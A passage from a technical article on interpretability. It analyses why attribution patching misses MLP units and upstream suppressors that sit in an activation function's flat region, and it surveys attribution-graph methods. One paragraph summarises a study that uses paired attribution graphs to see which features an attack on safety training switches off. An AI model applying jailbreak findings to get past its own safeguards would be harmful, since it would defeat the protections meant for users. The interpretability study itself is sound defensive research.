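The tails differ because the bell curve in GELU shrinks like $e^{-z^2/2}$, while the sigmoid in SiLU shrinks like $e^{z}$. Neither flat region has a sharp boundary, but if we count a tail as flat once its slope is within 0.05 of zero, GELU is flat below about -2.35 and SiLU below about -4.1. At the same pre-activation, a SiLU unit is less likely than a GELU unit to have a score very close to zero, though its score may be just as misleading.

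Software often approximates GELU, which changes the tail but not the conclusion. Hendrycks and Gimpel give two approximations, one based on tanh and the other, $z\,s(1.702z)$, on the sigmoid. *Ghost in the Kernel* (2026) describes the tanh version as common in practice. At -5, the slope is about -0.0000015 for the tanh version and about -0.0015 for the sigmoid version. Even the sigmoid version's slope gives an estimate of only -0.012 for a change of about 3.

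### Why large positive values are not a problem

ReLU, GELU and SiLU are flat only on the negative side. *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) writes each function as $z$ times a gate that rises from 0 to 1: a step for ReLU, $\Phi$ for GELU and the sigmoid for SiLU. For large negative $z$, the gate approaches zero faster than $|z|$ grows, so the product also approaches zero. For large positive $z$, the gate is close to 1, so the function is nearly $z$ and its slope is nearly 1.

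The gradient therefore gives a good estimate for a strongly active unit. If a SiLU unit goes from +8 on the clean prompt to +3 on the noise prompt, its output falls by 5.14, and the gradient estimate is 5.01. For GELU, both figures are 5.00.

Sigmoid and tanh flatten at both ends. When a sigmoid's input goes from +5 to -5, its output falls by 0.99, but its slope at +5 is only 0.0066, so the gradient estimate is a fall of 0.07. Softmax has the same problem because, as Kramár and colleagues point out, if only one attention key changes, the softmax becomes a sigmoid of that key's dot product with the query. The gradient can therefore fail for a token that receives nearly all of a head's attention or almost none. For an ordinary MLP unit, only the second kind of failure has a counterpart, so the units at risk are those that are off on the clean prompt.

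The original gated linear unit, which Shazeer took as a starting point, used a sigmoid gate, which is flat for both large negative and large positive inputs. Replacing the sigmoid with SiLU removed the flat region on the positive side. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) compares SwiGLU with a gate that does not keep growing for large positive inputs. A model that used such a gate could again saturate on the positive side.

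To keep training stable, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) adds flat regions to SwiGLU. It caps the gate component at 10 and restricts the up branch to values between -10 and 10, so the slope is zero beyond those limits. Suppose the up branch is 1 and the gate's pre-activation is 12 on the clean prompt and 3 on the noise prompt. The output falls from about 10 to 2.9, but the gradient with respect to the gate is zero on the clean prompt. The caps probably affect few units, because they are there to remove outliers, but in a model that has them, a large positive value doesn't guarantee a reliable gradient.

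### SwiGLU has two branches to fail

Write $g$ and $u$ for the pre-activations on a SwiGLU unit's gate and up branches, so that its output, the gated product, is

$$h = \text{SiLU}(g)\,u$$

Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, call this kind of split one between control and content: the up branch supplies a value, and the gate determines how much of it gets through. Differentiating with respect to each branch gives

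$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial g} = \text{SiLU}'(g)\,u, \qquad \frac{\partial h}{\partial u} = \text{SiLU}(g)$$

In a SwiGLU unit, each branch's gradient depends on the other branch's value. The gate's gradient is zero whenever $u = 0$, however steep SiLU is. The up branch's gradient is nearly zero when the gate's input is very negative.

Suppose a patch changes both branches, by $\Delta g$ and $\Delta u$, and write $\Delta S$ for the resulting change in $\text{SiLU}(g)$. With $g$ and $u$ at their clean values, the exact change in the output is

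$$\Delta h = u\,\Delta S + \text{SiLU}(g)\,\Delta u + \Delta S\,\Delta u$$

and the linear estimate is

$$\widehat{\Delta h} = u\,\text{SiLU}'(g)\,\Delta g + \text{SiLU}(g)\,\Delta u$$

The estimate gets the middle term of the exact formula right. It replaces $\Delta S$ in the first term with a linear approximation, which fails if the gate is in its flat region. It also omits the product $\Delta S\,\Delta u$, the part of the change that occurs only because both branches changed.

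The following cases all use the noise values $g = 3$ and $u = 2$, which give an output of 5.72. They differ in the unit's values of $g$ and $u$ on the clean prompt.

| Clean state | $g$ | $u$ | True change | Gate's part of the estimate | Up branch's part | Total estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate off | -8 | 2 | 5.72 | -0.05 | 0 | -0.05 |
| Up branch at zero | 1 | 0 | 5.72 | 0 | 1.46 | 1.46 |
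| Gate off and up branch at zero | -8 | 0 | 5.72 | 0 | -0.005 | -0.005 |

When only the gate is off, the failure is the same as in the SiLU example, but multiplied by the up branch's value of 2. The up branch doesn't change between prompts, so the whole effect comes through the gate, whose slope at -8 is -0.0023.

When only the up branch is at zero, the estimate is too low but still nonzero. The gate is open enough to pass some of the up branch's change, which gives $\text{SiLU}(1) \times 2 = 1.46$. The missing 4.25 comes from the gate opening further while the up branch rises.

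When the gate is off and the up branch is at zero, each branch blocks the other's gradient. The gate contributes $11 \times \text{SiLU}'(-8) \times 0 = 0$ to the linear estimate, and the up branch contributes $2 \times \text{SiLU}(-8) = -0.005$. The estimate leaves out the product term, which accounts for almost the entire change of 5.72. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (Shi and Fu, 2026) derives the second derivatives of gated units, and the mixed derivative across the two branches is $\text{SiLU}'(g)$. At a gate of -8, it would add only $11 \times 2 \times (-0.0023) = -0.05$, so a second-order estimate would also miss the effect.

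Whether a near-zero score is a false negative depends on what the analyst patches. In the last row of the table, patching only the gate gives $\text{SiLU}(3) \times 0 = 0$, and patching only the up branch gives -0.005. Each branch really has almost no effect on its own, as in Heimersheim and Nanda's toy circuit that needs both A and B. The effect of 5.72 appears only if the analyst patches something that feeds both branches, such as the residual stream entering the block.

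With the gate fixed, the unit's output is linear in $u$, so the estimate for patching the up branch alone is always exact at that output. When the analyst patches one branch at a time, only the gate can therefore produce a false negative inside the unit. For this to happen, the gate must be off (or at the bottom of SiLU's dip) on the clean prompt and open on the noise prompt, and the up branch must be nonzero on the clean prompt.

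GeGLU, which uses GELU for the gate, follows the same formulas but has a much flatter tail. Its estimate in the last row of the table would be about $-10^{-14}$.

### Taking the gradient from the other prompt

All these estimates use the gradient at the clean values. Using the gradient at the noise values instead turns most of the underestimates into overestimates. For the worked ReLU unit, the slope at +3 is 1, so the estimated change is $1 \times 5 = 5$, while the true change is 3. The estimate is too large because it applies a slope of 1 to the whole distance from -2 to +3, although the unit is flat from -2 to 0.

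| Unit | True change | Estimate with clean gradient | Estimate with noise gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, -2 to 3 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Squared ReLU, -2 to 3 | 9 | 0 | 30 |
| GELU, -2 to 3 | 3.04 | -0.43 | 5.06 |
| SiLU, -2 to 3 | 3.10 | -0.45 | 5.44 |
| SwiGLU, gate -8 to 3, up 0 to 2 | 5.72 | -0.005 | 29.7 |

(Every row gives the change from the clean to the noise values. Patching in the opposite direction reverses the signs.)

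GELU and SiLU overshoot slightly more than ReLU because their slopes at $z$ and $-z$ always add up to 1. For example, SiLU has a slope of -0.088 at -3, so its slope at +3 is 1.088. This symmetry follows from the gates, since $\Phi(z) + \Phi(-z) = 1$ and the same is true of the sigmoid. Shi and Fu use it to reconstruct the secret weights of a gated block from its responses to an input and its negation.

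The SwiGLU unit overshoots much more because its noise-side estimate counts the combined effect of the two branches more than once. The up branch alone contributes the full 5.72, since the gate is open at the noise value. The gate adds another $11 \times 1.088 \times 2 = 23.9$, as though its slope were about 1 all the way from -8.

Which units the ranking may miss also depends on which prompt the gradient is taken on. In the Colosseum and Louvre example, suppose one unit is active only for the Colosseum and another only for the Louvre. If the gradient is taken on the Colosseum prompt, the Colosseum unit gets a usable score, but the Louvre unit may disappear from the ranking. Taking the gradient on the Louvre prompt reverses this.

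That should concern an analyst who uses Nanda's setup, which takes the gradient on the corrupted prompt. A unit that helps to recall "Rome" may well be off when the prompt is about the Louvre, so its restoring effect could be large while its gradient is close to zero. If the analyst takes the gradient on the clean prompt instead, the units most at risk of being missed are those that the corrupted prompt would switch on, such as a unit that promotes "Paris". These units can also have large patch effects, but they are not part of how the model produced its original answer.

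### Which models use which unit

The original transformer used ReLU. BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-3 switched to GELU, which *Ghost in the Kernel* describes as the standard choice for a time. Kramár and colleagues tested attribution patching on Pythia models, which also use GELU. Many interpretability results therefore come from models whose units are ungated and have very flat tails.

Most newer open models use gated units. *Prox* (2026) describes SwiGLU as the most widely adopted kind and names Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral as examples. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) adds DeepSeek-V2 and Kimi K2. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language model architectures, lists OpenAI's GPT-OSS among the models that use SiLU. *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2026) says that Google's Gemma 2 uses GeGLU.

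| Unit | Where it is flat | Models |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Exactly flat below 0 | Original transformer |
| Squared ReLU | Exactly flat below 0 | Nemotron 3 |
| GELU | Nearly flat below about -2.35 | BERT, GPT-2, GPT-3, Pythia |
| GeGLU | Gate as for GELU; gate gradient also zero when the up branch is 0 | Gemma 2 |
| SwiGLU | Gate nearly flat below about -4.1; gate gradient also zero when the up branch is 0 | Llama 3, Qwen3, Mistral, DeepSeek-V2, Kimi K2 |
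| SwiGLU with caps | As for SwiGLU, and also flat beyond the caps | DeepSeek-V4 |

Developers adopted gated units because they improve the model's predictions, not because they make gradients easier to interpret. In Shazeer's comparison of models of equal size, log-perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 1.636 with SwiGLU and 1.633 with GeGLU, compared with 1.677 for ReLU and 1.679 for GELU. Shazeer had no explanation for the improvement.

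Squared ReLU may perform worse than SwiGLU for the same reason. *Training nGPT* (2026) first used the squared ReLU of the Nemotron 3 architecture for comparison. Switching to SwiGLU made training up to 5% slower but lowered the training loss, by a margin that grew to 1% in the larger runs. The paper suggests making SwiGLU the default for its design.

Raschka's observation that the move to gated blocks mattered more than the move from GELU to SiLU seems right for attribution. SiLU's negative tail is less flat than GELU's, but the up branch in a gated block adds a new way for the gradient to vanish, even when the gate is on a steep part of its curve.

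## Which parts of the network lose credit when a unit is switched off?

Attribution patching usually scores a switched-off unit's post-activation well, but the unit's zero slope can cause the method to miss the pre-activation and earlier components that act through the unit, such as an attention head or a unit in a previous layer. The method may therefore rank the unit near the top and give a score of zero to whatever switched it off.

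### The unit and its inputs

In an ungated MLP block, replacing a unit's pre-activation $z$ has exactly the same effect as replacing its post-activation $a = \phi(z)$. The rest of the model receives only $a$, and setting $z$ to its noise value sets $a$ to its noise value too. The two attribution scores can still be very different:

$$\hat{I}(a) = (a_{\text{noise}} - a_{\text{clean}})\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a}, \qquad \hat{I}(z) = (z_{\text{noise}} - z_{\text{clean}})\,\phi'(z_{\text{clean}})\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a}$$

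The post-activation score uses the actual change in the unit's output, which the two forward passes have already computed. The pre-activation score predicts that change from the slope at the clean value. The results below are for a unit whose pre-activation goes from -2 to +3, with the unit's output as the metric.

| Function | Patch effect at either site | Score at the pre-activation | Score at the post-activation |
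|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| GELU | 3.04 | -0.43 | 3.04 |
| SiLU | 3.10 | -0.45 | 3.10 |

Scoring the post-activation effectively replaces $\phi'(z_{\text{clean}})$ with the secant slope between the two prompts. This is DeepLIFT's Rescale rule applied to a single unit.

Kramár and colleagues score neurons at the post-activation for this reason. They note that this choice makes no difference to activation patching but makes the metric closer to linear in the patched value. For averages over many prompt pairs, they recommend plain attribution patching at neurons and other sites that are not immediately before a nonlinearity. This excludes attention keys and queries, which feed straight into the softmax. For a single prompt pair, they recommend their improved variant, AtP\*, but its extra step for neurons deals with cancelling effects, not saturation.

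Choosing the post-activation doesn't help the components that feed the unit. Suppose an earlier component has the value $c$ and adds $wc$ to the unit's pre-activation. Its score through this unit is

$$(c_{\text{noise}} - c_{\text{clean}}) \cdot w \cdot \phi'(z_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a}$$

For an earlier component, the product of derivatives includes the unit's slope, whichever site within that component the analyst chooses. Every path through the switched-off unit adds nothing to that component's credit, whether the path starts at a neuron, an attention head or the embedding of a word in the prompt.

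Most components act through many units at once, so they tend to lose only part of their score. For example, a component might feed three ReLU units with clean pre-activations of 3, -2 and -6, and patching it might raise each by 5. The units' outputs then rise by 5, 3 and 0, so if the metric is their sum, the patch effect is 8. The attribution score is only 5 because it leaves out the second unit. It also leaves out the third, but that causes no error because the third unit stays off. If the metric depended only on the second unit, the component would have a patch effect of 3 and a score of zero. Among upstream components, the worst false negatives are therefore those that act mainly through units that the patch would switch on.

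An analyst who finds the unit but not its inputs has only part of the explanation. The list shows that a neuron would change the answer if it took its noise value, but not which earlier part of the model kept it off on the clean prompt.

The unit itself can also lose credit when it is upstream of another unit that is off, because $\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial a$ depends on the slopes of later units. Suppose the first unit's output $a$ feeds a second ReLU unit with pre-activation $a - 2$, and the metric is the second unit's output. When $a$ goes from 0 to 3, the metric goes from 0 to 1. But the second unit is off on the clean prompt, so the gradient is zero and the first unit's post-activation scores $3 \times 0 = 0$. Zhang and Wang trace most of the error they measure to the network after the patched component.

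### A suppressor that scores zero

The missing input is often a suppressor, a component that keeps a unit off. Suppose the pre-activation of a ReLU unit is

$$z = 3 - s$$

where $s$ is the activation of an earlier component. On the clean prompt $s = 5$, so $z = -2$ and the unit is off. On the noise prompt $s = 0$, so $z = 3$ and the unit outputs 3. Patching $s$ to 0 in the clean run switches the unit on and raises the output by 3.

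The attribution score for $s$ is the product of its change, its weight into the unit and the unit's slope:

$$(0 - 5) \times (-1) \times 0 = 0$$

The score for the unit's post-activation is $(3 - 0) \times 1 = 3$. Both nodes have a patch effect of 3, but only the unit appears in the ranking. With GELU, the suppressor gets the same wrong-signed score of -0.43 as the unit's pre-activation.

The problem affects strong suppressors but not weak ones. In the next table, the clean value of $s$ varies while its noise value stays at 0.

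| $s$ on the clean prompt | Pre-activation | ReLU: effect | ReLU: score | GELU: effect | GELU: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.15 | 2.17 |
| 5 | -2 | 3 | 0 | 3.04 | -0.43 |
| 8 | -5 | 3 | 0 | 3.00 | -0.00006 |

While the unit stays on, the suppressor's attribution score is exact for ReLU and nearly exact for GELU. Once the suppressor has driven the unit well into its flat region, the score falls to near zero, even though the suppressor's effect is largest there. Ranking components by score would therefore place one that only reduces the unit's activation above one that switches the unit off.

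### Why inhibition is the harder case

An excitatory component, one that pushes a unit's pre-activation up, doesn't have this problem on a prompt where it turns the unit on, because the unit is then on the steep part of its curve. A suppressor that turns the unit off puts it in the flat region, where the gradient is zero. Suppose $z = e - 2$, with $e = 5$ on the clean prompt and 0 on the noise prompt. Patching $e$ lowers the output by 3, and the attribution score is -5. The score overstates the effect, but an analyst who checks the top of the list will find the component.

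The two cases swap if the gradient comes from the noise prompt.

| Component active on the clean prompt | Patch effect | Score with clean gradient | Score with noise gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excitatory, $z = e - 2$ | -3 | -5 | 0 |
| Suppressor, $z = 3 - s$ | 3 | 0 | 5 |

An analyst who uses Nanda's setup will probably find suppressors of this kind but may miss excitatory components. Running the method in both directions and keeping any component that scores highly in either would find both types, though this requires another backward pass and adds some false positives.

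With the clean gradient, an excitatory component that is active only on the noise prompt can also score zero. Like the unit that promotes "Paris", it did not contribute to the original answer, whereas the suppressor was active on the clean prompt and helped produce that answer.

A suppressor's score of zero can also be correct. Suppose a unit's pre-activation would be 3 without two components that each subtract 5. With both present, it is $3 - 5 - 5 = -7$, and removing either one raises it only to -2, so the unit stays off. As with the capped sum in the DeepLIFT example, neither component has a patch effect on its own.

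Researchers studying image models had encountered the same asymmetry. In *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) ask how a network stops a feature that detects bananas from responding to a duck's bill. They argue that the standard tools are badly suited to this question because nearly all of them rely on inputs that strongly excite a feature. Searching for the inputs with the most negative pre-activation doesn't help much either. ReLU outputs zero for every negative value, so negative weights that only make a negative value more negative don't reduce the training loss.

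Their alternative is to look for images that both excite and inhibit a feature, since these are the images that would wrongly activate it without its negative weights. They attribute the feature's value before the ReLU, so the ReLU's zero slope doesn't affect the calculation, and they add up the positive and negative contributions separately. For a curve detector, this finds images with an exciting curve in one place and an inhibiting curve in another.

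Hamblin and colleagues also caution that a large negative contribution recovered this way may not reflect meaningful suppression. A network that represents more features than it has dimensions must let them overlap, and negative weights may then only cancel the resulting interference. The researchers trained small networks to compute the absolute value of six separate inputs. With 12 hidden units, each output received contributions only from its own input. As they reduced the hidden layer to 6 units, outputs increasingly received positive and negative contributions from unrelated inputs.

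Language models contain features that suppress other features. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studies how a model detects a concept, such as bread, that researchers have injected into its activations. It identifies a "gate" feature in layer 45 and earlier features, called evidence carriers, that normally suppress the gate. Removing the evidence carriers raised the gate's activation, while removing comparison features with weak attribution left it close to its baseline. The researchers identified the carriers by removing earlier features and measuring the gate directly, which works even where the gate's slope is zero.

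### Scores for connections

Attribution patching can also score an edge, the direct connection from one component to another. To measure the edge's true effect, we change only what the first component contributes directly to the second, hold everything between them at its clean value, and let the rest of the model recompute. The first-order estimate of this effect is the change in that contribution multiplied by the gradient at the *input* of the receiving component.

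If an edge leads into an MLP unit, it ends at the unit's pre-activation, so the gradient includes the unit's slope. In the suppressor example, the edge from $s$ to the unit has a true effect of 3 but a score of zero. Node scores can be computed at the post-activation to avoid the slope, but this doesn't work for edges, which by definition end at the unit's input.

Kramár and colleagues describe this failure in an appendix and propose a correction. They use the linear approximation only as far as the unit's pre-activation, then apply the real activation function, and multiply the resulting change by the gradient at the unit's output. For the suppressor, the steps are:

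1. The change in $s$ raises the pre-activation by $(-5) \times (-1) = 5$, from -2 to 3.
2. The recomputed output is $\text{ReLU}(3) = 3$, a change of 3.
3. The gradient at the unit's output is 1, so the corrected edge score is 3.

When each neuron is a separate node, the correction doesn't increase the number of multiplications. It takes much more compute when each node is a whole MLP layer, although edges into MLP layers are a small minority of all edges. Kramár and colleagues work out how much compute the correction needs, but their experiments score nodes, not edges.

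The correction accounts for saturation only at the unit where the edge ends. In the chain with a second switched-off unit, where the metric is $\text{ReLU}(a - 2)$ and $a = \text{ReLU}(3 - s)$, it correctly scores the edge between the two units as 1. The edge from $s$ to the first unit still scores zero. The recomputed change in $a$ is 3, but the gradient at $a$ passes back through the second unit, whose slope is zero.

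An analyst can avoid this problem by tracing backwards one unit at a time. After finding the second unit, the analyst checks what changed its pre-activation and finds that $a$ raised it by 3. For the first unit, the same check shows that $s$ raised the pre-activation by 5. Neither step uses a slope from the flat region, because a pre-activation is a linear function of the unit's direct inputs (apart from layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before each block). This method requires a separate calculation for every unit instead of one backward pass for the whole model.

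### Sites in a SwiGLU unit

A SwiGLU unit has more places to patch, and their true effects are no longer the same. Its output is $h = \text{SiLU}(g)\,u$, so replacing only the gate branch $g$ or only the up branch $u$ is a different experiment from replacing the gated product $h$. Suppose the clean values are $g = -2$ and $u = 1$, the noise values are $g = 3$ and $u = 2$, and the metric is $h$.

| Site | Patch effect | Score | What the score can miss at this unit |
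|---|---|---|---|
| Gated product $h$ | 5.95 | 5.95 | Nothing |
| Gate branch before SiLU, $g$ | 3.10 | -0.45 | A gate that is off on the clean prompt and opens on the noise prompt |
| Gate branch after SiLU | 3.10 | 3.10 | Nothing, for this patch alone |
| Up branch $u$ | -0.24 | -0.24 | Nothing, for this patch alone |
| Component that feeds both branches | 5.95 | -0.69 | The gate opening, and the joint effect of both branches |

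The gated product in a SwiGLU unit corresponds to the post-activation in a ReLU unit. Its score uses the measured change in the unit's output, so neither the gate's slope nor the up branch's value can hide that change. This makes the gated product the site to score when finding out which SwiGLU units matter.

The up branch's score of -0.24 is the exact effect of changing only $u$ while the gate stays almost shut. The up branch plays a larger part in the full change of 5.95 than this score suggests, because the same change in $u$ has an effect of 2.86 when the gate is open at its noise value.

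Upstream components lose the most credit, as they do with ReLU. Here the score of -0.69 is about a ninth the size of the true effect and has the wrong sign. A suppressor can hold a SwiGLU unit at zero either by pushing the gate into its flat region or by cancelling the up branch. If it acts on the up branch while the gate is open, it still gets credit, because the unit is linear in $u$. But components that would have opened the gate further get none, because the gate's gradient is multiplied by $u = 0$.

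### Features that are missing from attribution graphs

Many researchers now work with learned features instead of individual neurons, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A transcoder is a wide network trained to predict an MLP block's output from its input. Each hidden unit is a feature, and nearly all features are exactly zero on a given input. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) uses transcoders to draw attribution graphs, which show how features contribute to one another and to the next token on a single prompt. Its transcoders for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, contain up to 30 million features, of which around a hundred are active at each token position.

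An attribution graph includes only active features. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is the derivative of the target's pre-activation with respect to it. The calculation treats attention patterns and normalisation factors as constants, so a feature's pre-activation is exactly the sum of its incoming edges.

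This method avoids the flat-slope problem because each edge ends at a pre-activation. If the suppressed unit in the earlier example were a transcoder feature, its incoming edges would be -5 from the suppressor and +3 from its other inputs, and their sum of -2 would explain why the feature is off. But the feature's activation is zero, so all its outgoing edges are zero and the graph leaves it out, along with the edge from the suppressor. The suppressor may still appear, since it is active, but without the edge that explains its importance. If it does little else, it may be removed too, because pruning keeps the nodes with the most influence on the output.

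The graph omits inactive features because it measures each feature's contribution relative to zero, and setting a feature to zero when it is already zero changes nothing. This is a different failure from a vanishing gradient. The omission counts as a false negative only if we are asking what would happen if the feature took the value it has on another prompt.

Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this limitation with Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model has "can't answer" features that push it to decline a question, and features for familiar people and known answers suppress them. The model answers "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but apologises when asked the same about Michael Batkin, an invented name. It answers the Jordan question partly because the "can't answer" features are off or only weakly active. Explaining why the model hallucinates an answer also requires explaining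 what kept those features inactive, which a standard graph can't do.

An analyst who already suspects a particular inactive feature can add it to the graph by hand. Ameisen and colleagues point out that this requires a hypothesis, and one of the method's main attractions is that researchers can explore a mechanism without one. Choosing which feature to add is difficult because there are tens of millions of inactive ones.

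They found the "can't answer" features by comparing pairs of prompts, one with a known name and one with an unknown name, and looking at features active on at least one prompt of each pair. They expect this strategy to be important in future work. It uses the same information as attribution patching at the post-activation, where the noise prompt shows which features could have been on. With about a hundred active features per position, a pair of prompts yields at most about two hundred candidates at each position. But the analyst has to think of a second prompt that switches the right feature on.

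They also suggest removing active features one at a time and recording which inactive features turn on. This search needs no second prompt. It would find the feature in the example with one suppressor, but not in the example with two, because removing either suppressor alone leaves the feature off.

Studying the transcoder's weights across all prompts doesn't solve the problem either. Many of those weights are interference between unrelated features. An obvious way to filter them out is to keep only pairs of features that are often active together, but a strong suppressor and its target rarely are, so the filter would delete the suppressive connections that matter here.

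Some transcoders use a top-k activation function, which keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations and sets the rest to zero. If three features have pre-activations of 5, 4 and 3 and $k$ is 2, the third is off even though its pre-activation is positive. The other two suppress it without any negative weight into it, so even a full decomposition of its pre-activation would not reveal them. Zhang and Wang leave the extra error from ReLU and top-k dictionaries to future work.

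### Attempts to include inactive features

The problem was still open in 2025, when researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode reviewed the method. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues write that attribution graphs explain why a model behaved one way but not why it didn't behave differently, and they ask how to identify the suppressive edges that mattered.

The standard software, the open-source library *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), computes all the edges into a feature with one backward pass from that feature's input. It still attributes only to non-zero features, according to its PyPI description.

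*Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) applies the paired-prompt strategy to attacks on a model's safety training. It draws one graph for an ordinary request and another for the same kind of request with an attack added, then lists the features that disappear. In one failed attack, eight features disappeared, all between layers 25 and 31 of a 32-layer model. The paper suggests that these features were involved in writing recipes, the subject of the ordinary request, rather than in safety behaviour. A graph of the attacked prompt alone would not have revealed them. The comparison doesn't identify what switched the features off, so the suppressors have to be found separately.

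In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) come closer to tracing the suppressors themselves, in an image-generation model. They start each graph from one chosen feature and decompose its pre-activation, which they note remains informative when the feature is inactive. In the suppressor example, such a graph would start from the feature at -2 and show the contribution of -5. However, the graph's sources are still only active features, so if a suppressor is missing because something else suppressed it, tracing stops there. The researcher also has to choose the starting feature. Mazur and colleagues did so by browsing the dictionary or comparing prompts, inspecting roughly 2,000 features and building about 150 graphs.

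Another option is to build the graph from the model's own neurons, as *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) does. This removes the transcoder's reconstruction error. The definition of a node also no longer excludes suppressed neurons, because a GELU or SwiGLU neuron is almost never exactly zero. But a suppressed neuron's activation is still close to zero, and so is its contribution to later computation. The paper treats 10 to 100 active units as the practical range for a graph, and a suppressed neuron is unlikely to be among them.

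## How often are important units missed, and how can an analyst tell?

Attribution patching underestimates effects mainly at units that are off on the clean prompt. In most language models, most MLP units are off or nearly off on any given token, but few of these would change the output if patched. The share of important units that the method misses is therefore much lower than the share of units that are off.

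### How many units are off

The clearest counts of inactive units come from older ReLU models, where "off" means exactly zero. In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2022) found that on average only 3.0% of MLP units in T5-Base, a Google language model, were nonzero for a given input. The share was even smaller in larger models. The pattern appeared at every depth and even in models trained on random labels, so it does not depend on the structure of language.

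Some of these units never turn on. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, studied OPT, a family of ReLU models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of units stayed at zero throughout a large, varied collection of text. A score of zero is almost certainly correct for these dead units. But many of the live units in the early layers respond only to one particular token or short phrase, so they are off nearly all the time. A noise prompt that contains a unit's token switches it on.

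GELU and SiLU units almost never output exactly zero, so any count of inactive units depends on a threshold. *Stochastic activations* (2025) reports that about 80% of the activations in a 1.5-billion-parameter model were zero after fine-tuning with ReLU, whereas with SiLU they were not sparse at all. For LLaMA-2, which uses SwiGLU, *Mixture-of-Channels* (2025) reports that about 70% of the inputs to SiLU are negative, and counts those units as suppressed.

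However, SiLU's tail is flat only below about -4.1, so not every negative input is in the flat region, and 70% is an upper limit on the share of LLaMA-2's gates that are. The gradient can still mislead well outside that region. A gate at -0.5 has a slope of 0.26, so the linear estimate for a move to +3 is 0.91, while the true change in SiLU is 3.05.

Small changes among negative values can matter too. In *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) selected neurons whose pre-activations have an unusually non-Gaussian distribution and set their negative pre-activations to zero. Doing this to 2% of neurons doubled the perplexity of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, while Qwen3 8B required 5%. Editing 1% also sharply reduced accuracy on grammar tests, but editing the same number of random neurons did not. A first-order estimate can get the sign of such an edit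 wrong. Raising a gate from -3 to 0 increases SiLU by 0.14, but extrapolating from the slope at -3 gives a fall of 0.26.

Gates that open wide are rare but account for much of the output. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* found that in SwiGLU models with 9 million parameters, only 2.7% of gate pre-activations were above 0.88, but those gates supplied 49% of the gated products' total squared size. In models with 30 million parameters, the figures were 5.0% and 55%. A patch that opens one more gate this far could therefore have a large effect, and the gradient underestimates this kind of change.

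These figures may not carry over to other models. *ReLU Strikes Back* (2023) compares OPT models of 1.3 billion parameters trained from scratch with four different activation functions. Their pre-activation distributions started out the same but gradually diverged, with ReLU's becoming more concentrated around zero. An analyst working on a new model should measure its pre-activations directly, which takes only a forward pass.

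### When an off unit becomes a miss

A unit that is off for the clean prompt causes a false negative only if the patch would turn it on. To estimate roughly how often this happens, suppose each ReLU unit is on with probability $p$, independently for each prompt. The share of units that are off for the clean prompt and on for the noise prompt is then $p(1-p)$. A unit's output can differ between the prompts only if the unit is on for at least one of them, and the share of such units is $1-(1-p)^2$.

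| Units on per prompt | Off on the clean prompt, on for the noise prompt | As a share of units on for at least one prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2.9% | 49% |
| 20% | 16% | 44% |
| 30% | 21% | 41% |

When few units are on, few units switch from off to on, but those that do make up nearly half of the units that could have any effect. If we score these units at their pre-activations, they all get zero.

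Real prompt pairs have fewer crossings than this because analysts choose prompts that differ in only a word or two. In Kramár and colleagues' city example, the clean prompt names Barcelona and the noise prompt names Beijing. Each position in these models receives information only from earlier ones, so every activation before the city's name is identical on the two prompts and no unit there can cross. If neither prompt is unusual, about as many units should still switch on as switch off.

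*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) describes neurons that recur in models trained from different random starting points and seem especially likely to cross between off and on. Their pre-activations are usually negative but occasionally very positive, as expected of a neuron that responds to one specific feature. If only the noise prompt contains that feature, patching could turn the neuron from off to strongly on.

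Some MLP blocks are so close to linear that saturation may matter little, but this varies by model and layer. Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, replaced one MLP block of GPT-2 Medium at a time with the best-fitting linear function. In layers 2 to 15, this raised perplexity by only 1.6% to 2.5%. The increases were larger in the Pythia models that Kramár and colleagues tested, and replacing the first block of Pythia-2.8B raised perplexity by 513%.

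The gradient may be inaccurate even where the replacement barely affects the model's performance. The fitted function averages a unit's behaviour over thousands of tokens, while attribution patching uses the slope on one prompt. If a ReLU unit's pre-activations follow a standard normal distribution, the best-fitting line has a slope of 0.5, but the gradient on any single token is either 0 or 1.

### What the AtP\* experiments measured

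Kramár and colleagues ran the most thorough test to date of how often attribution patching misses important components. They measured the true effect of every node with activation patching, then checked where attribution patching had ranked the important ones. They used four Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. The nodes were MLP neurons in one set of experiments and the queries, keys, values and outputs of attention heads in the other.

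The tests used three single prompt pairs: the city example, a sentence where the model must name the person who receives a drink, and a pair of unrelated passages. They also used two larger sets, one of 120 pairs about who receives something and one of 100 pairs where the model must choose between "a" and "an".

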